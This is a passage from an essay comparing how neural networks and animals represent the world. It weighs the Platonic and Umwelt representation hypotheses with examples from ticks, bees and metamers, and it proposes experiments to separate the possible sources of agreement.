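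Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer more support for shared structure in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They tested whether the step from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", points in the same direction in two networks after rotating one network's space to match the other's. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the average across concepts was 0.91 for pairs of language models, 0.73 for pairs of vision networks and 0.49 between vision and language. Untrained networks scored near zero, so the agreement must come from training.

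However, Shang and colleagues first rescaled each network's space so that its representations varied equally in every direction. This removes differences in how much weight the networks give each dimension, so two animals that differed mainly in those weights might look much more alike after the same rescaling.

### Overlapping Umwelten

Bosch and colleagues call their version of the local-tuning view the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, two networks, or two species, have aligned representations because their constraints overlap. A network's Umwelt depends on its architecture (how its parts connect), its training data and the task it learns. A network that identifies dog breeds and one that detects tumours pick up different features, and neither is a better model of the world.

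Bosch and colleagues argue that differences between networks and people are systematic rather than noise. For example, most conventionally trained vision networks rely more on texture and less on overall shape than people do. Species also differ systematically, but the bee's receptors and the capuchins' cones show that a systematic difference doesn't have to be an adaptation.

A network's architecture plays a role rather like an animal's ancestry. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on a global measure of similarity, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The untrained models' similar construction was enough to produce a high score, and training made the models less alike. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three language models of one type were more similar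 to each other than to a fourth of a different type. However, it used only four models, and the nearest-neighbour score didn't separate the two types.

Untrained networks scored high on this measure but near zero on Shang's. Researchers therefore need to test untrained networks with the same measure before attributing any agreement to what networks have learned about the world.

### Is a tick a counterexample?

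Huh and colleagues could reply that the differences between animals don't count against their hypothesis. They limit their argument to systems that perform well at many tasks, and they accept that a special-purpose system may find shortcuts. A tick, which needs only a smell, warmth and the feel of hair, is highly special-purpose. They also accept that two systems can't converge fully if they receive different information. So if a bee confuses two petals that differ only in how much red light they reflect, that isn't evidence about how it would represent them if it could see the difference.

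Their mathematical argument makes this condition exact. It concerns networks that learn to judge whether two observations tend to occur close together in time. For the best such network, apart from a constant,

similarity of a and b = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If every event produces its own distinct observation in each sense, these probabilities are the same for sight, sound or text. Networks using any of these should then arrive at the same similarities.

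Metamers break this condition. Suppose a bird can distinguish two kinds of berry by their ultraviolet reflection, but a person can't. Each kind is present 10% of the time, and the two are never present together. A beetle is also present 10% of the time. It occurs with the first berry 8% of the time and with the second 1% of the time. For the bird, the similarity between the beetle and the first berry is log (0.08 / 0.01), or about 2.1, and the similarity between the beetle and the second berry is log 1, or 0. The person sees one kind of berry, present 20% of the time and with the beetle 9% of the time, so the similarity is log (0.09 / 0.02), or about 1.5. Both have learned the statistics perfectly, but they end up with different similarity spaces.

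No animal with eyes meets the condition exactly, because every eye has metamers, which are physically different lights that it can't tell apart. Photographs and captions don't meet it either, because many pictures fit the same caption. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that assuming the condition makes the table of similarities identical for every sense from the start.

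Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which two systems can align only as closely as their shared information allows. They found that more detailed captions improved alignment between text and images. Koepke and colleagues found the same for captions up to about 100–250 words, but beyond that length alignment stopped improving and remained well below that between two vision networks. Missing information therefore seems to explain only part of the gap, although even a long caption leaves out a lot.

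Given this reply, ticks and bees aren't evidence against the hypothesis, but agreement between animals can't be used to support it either unless those animals meet the same conditions.

### Natural selection and training

Huh and colleagues call the causes of convergence "selective pressures", which suggests a comparison with evolution. Natural selection keeps inherited traits that help animals reproduce, whereas training adjusts the numbers inside a single network to reduce its errors. Training is therefore closer to how a young bat learns that wide objects return loud echoes. The architecture and sensors an engineer chooses are more like the traits the bat inherits.

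Animals and large language models also face different pressures. An animal has to find energy and move a body, and it may die before it has learned much. A language model doesn't have to feed itself, and predicting text about almost everything gives it a far wider range of tasks than a tick has. The argument that having many tasks leaves little room for representations to differ is therefore stronger for these models than for most animals. Even if the models converged, it wouldn't follow that evolution should make animals converge, and the differences between animals don't show that models will stay different.

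Most networks also learn from things people made, which gives them a source of agreement that wild animals lack, even those living in the same meadow. People choose what to photograph, use cameras that record colour for human eyes, and write captions about what they notice. Bosch and colleagues suspect that networks agree with one another, and with human brains, because they all share a human-centred Umwelt.

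Huh and colleagues roughly recovered the human arrangement of colours from how colours occur together in photographs, and also from how colour words occur together in text. Both sources depend on human colour vision, so they are not independent routes to the same structure. Neither records ultraviolet, which bees can see, so a bee's colour space would be hard to recover from them, even though the bee sees the same flowers. *Reality and Practice* notes that the end point in Huh's mathematical argument is a statistic of whatever process generated the data. If that process is people taking photographs, the networks may be converging on representations that reflect human habits as well as the world.

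The doubt about odour maps trained on the same perfume databases also applies to comparisons between language models and the human brain. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and concluded that larger and better language models tend to match brain activity more closely. But in one of those studies, this advantage shrank or reversed once the researchers accounted for the greater number of values in larger models' representations. Even a genuine match would be with humans, who wrote the text the models were trained on.

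Agreement between representations also doesn't settle what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old philosophical problem to networks. If a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog, correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". One answer is that the meaning depends on the state's function. A tick's response to butyric acid evolved because it led to mammals, so one can say that it represents mammals and that a decoy with the same smell fools the tick. Networks have no such evolutionary history, but Landau and Keren suggest that learning could give their states a function. Alignment scores don't measure function, so two networks could have the same similarity space and use it for different things, as the fruit flies do with noni.

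### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test where the agreement comes from by changing one possible source at a time.

| Possible source of agreement | What to change | Expected result if this is the main source |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made data | Replace photographs and captions with recordings from non-human sensors, without human labels | Agreement with ordinary networks largely disappears |
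| Similar architecture | Compare untrained networks, then train different architectures on the same data | Untrained networks of one type already agree; different types agree much less after training |
| Overlapping tasks | Use the same surroundings and sensors but reward different behaviour | Networks with the same task agree; the others don't |
| Structure in the world | Break the links between properties, so that, for example, an object's echo no longer goes with its appearance | Agreement between senses survives the other three changes but not this one |

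A simulated wood would make all four changes possible. Some networks could explore it by echo and others by light, and some could be rewarded for finding fruit and others for avoiding predators. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares networks that learn to predict the same environment, and reports evidence of convergence, with limits that depend on architecture. But all its networks learn to predict, so it can't show what happens when their goals differ.

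Tasks and structure would be the hardest to separate, because almost any task in a wood involves avoiding trees. The most useful test would use a distinction that helps with neither task, such as between rocks and fallen logs that are equally easy to climb over and never hide food or predators. If the echo network and the light network both grouped the rocks apart from the logs, overlapping tasks would be a poor explanation. The researchers would have to choose the distinction before training the networks, and then measure agreement at several values of k.

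Such comparisons could also include animals. Bosch and colleagues want to know which networks would cluster with mice rather than people, and existing results already place monkeys closer than people to networks trained without captions. Researchers could give a network a bee's three receptor types, train it to find nectar, and test whether it confuses the same flowers as real bees do. A second network could have the same receptors but a different task, such as finding a nest entrance. If only the first made the same mistakes as foraging bees, that would favour the Umwelt hypothesis. If both did, the task would matter less than the receptors and the flowers themselves.
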